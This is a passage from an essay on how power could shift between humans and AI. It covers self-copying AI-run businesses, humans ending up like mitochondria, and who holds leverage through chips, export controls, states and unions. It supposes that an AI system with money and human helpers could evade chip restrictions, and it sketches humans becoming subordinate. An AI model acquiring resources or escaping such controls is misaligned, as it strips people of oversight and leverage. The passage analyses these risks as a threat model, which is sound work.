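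- *AI lineages that join with people.* AI systems reproduce and evolve separately at first, then they and humans come to depend on each other, as partners in a symbiosis do.
- *AI that children inherit.* Each child receives an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, so that a family's human and artificial traits pass down together.

The version closest to a race involves businesses. Companies compete and differ from one another, but they don't usually have offspring. If a company's routines, knowledge and decisions were all in its AI software, somebody could copy the software to a new site and recruit new staff, and the result would closely resemble the parent company. Competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that copied themselves best. Rainey expects these businesses to select and keep employees who comply with the AI's routines. Restaurant chains do something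 similar today with their operating manuals, although human managers still write them.

When two microbes merged long ago, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

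Mitochondria show that being needed doesn't guarantee leverage. A cell depends on the energy its mitochondria provide to stay alive, but this gives them no leverage because they can't leave. They can also stop being needed. Mohseni describes a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the work it had needed one for.

Rainey acknowledges that this is speculative. Employees, unlike mitochondria, can resign, organise and vote. The comparison becomes more apt as those options become less effective, which could happen even if no AI is hostile or self-sufficient.

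### Who holds the leverage

A few companies and states now hold much of the leverage. Owners of AI companies decide which models to train, restore and retire. TSMC, ASML and the memory makers control supplies that nobody else can provide. Since 2022, the United States has used its influence over those suppliers to limit China's access to advanced chips.

Those export controls show that control over chips gives real but incomplete leverage. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. If buyers can get around a superpower's restrictions, an AI system with money and human helpers might do so too, at least on a smaller scale.

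States also have formal powers they may not be able to use well. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that a government can have legal authority over the AI in its hospitals, schools and police forces but lack the technical ability to check how it works. Targeted restoration would then be impossible, because officials wouldn't know which systems deserved it.

The public's leverage is spread across votes, work and purchases, and most individuals are easy to replace. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group controls what AI depends on. Until AI is nearly independent, that group stays better off than it was before AI, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. Everybody else needs a well-aligned AI much earlier, or needs the small group to share. Mohseni treats whether the group would share as an alignment question about people.

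Ordinary people can strengthen their position by acting through an organisation that is hard to bypass. An electricians' union can be hard to bypass during a construction boom, though it will lose power if the industry trains enough non-members. A government that answers to its voters could do more. After a major failure, for example, it could let power companies reconnect only the AI systems that had passed an independent inspection. Owners then couldn't restore their own systems without a check on how those systems had behaved, but a rival state might restore its systems without any inspection and resume competing first.
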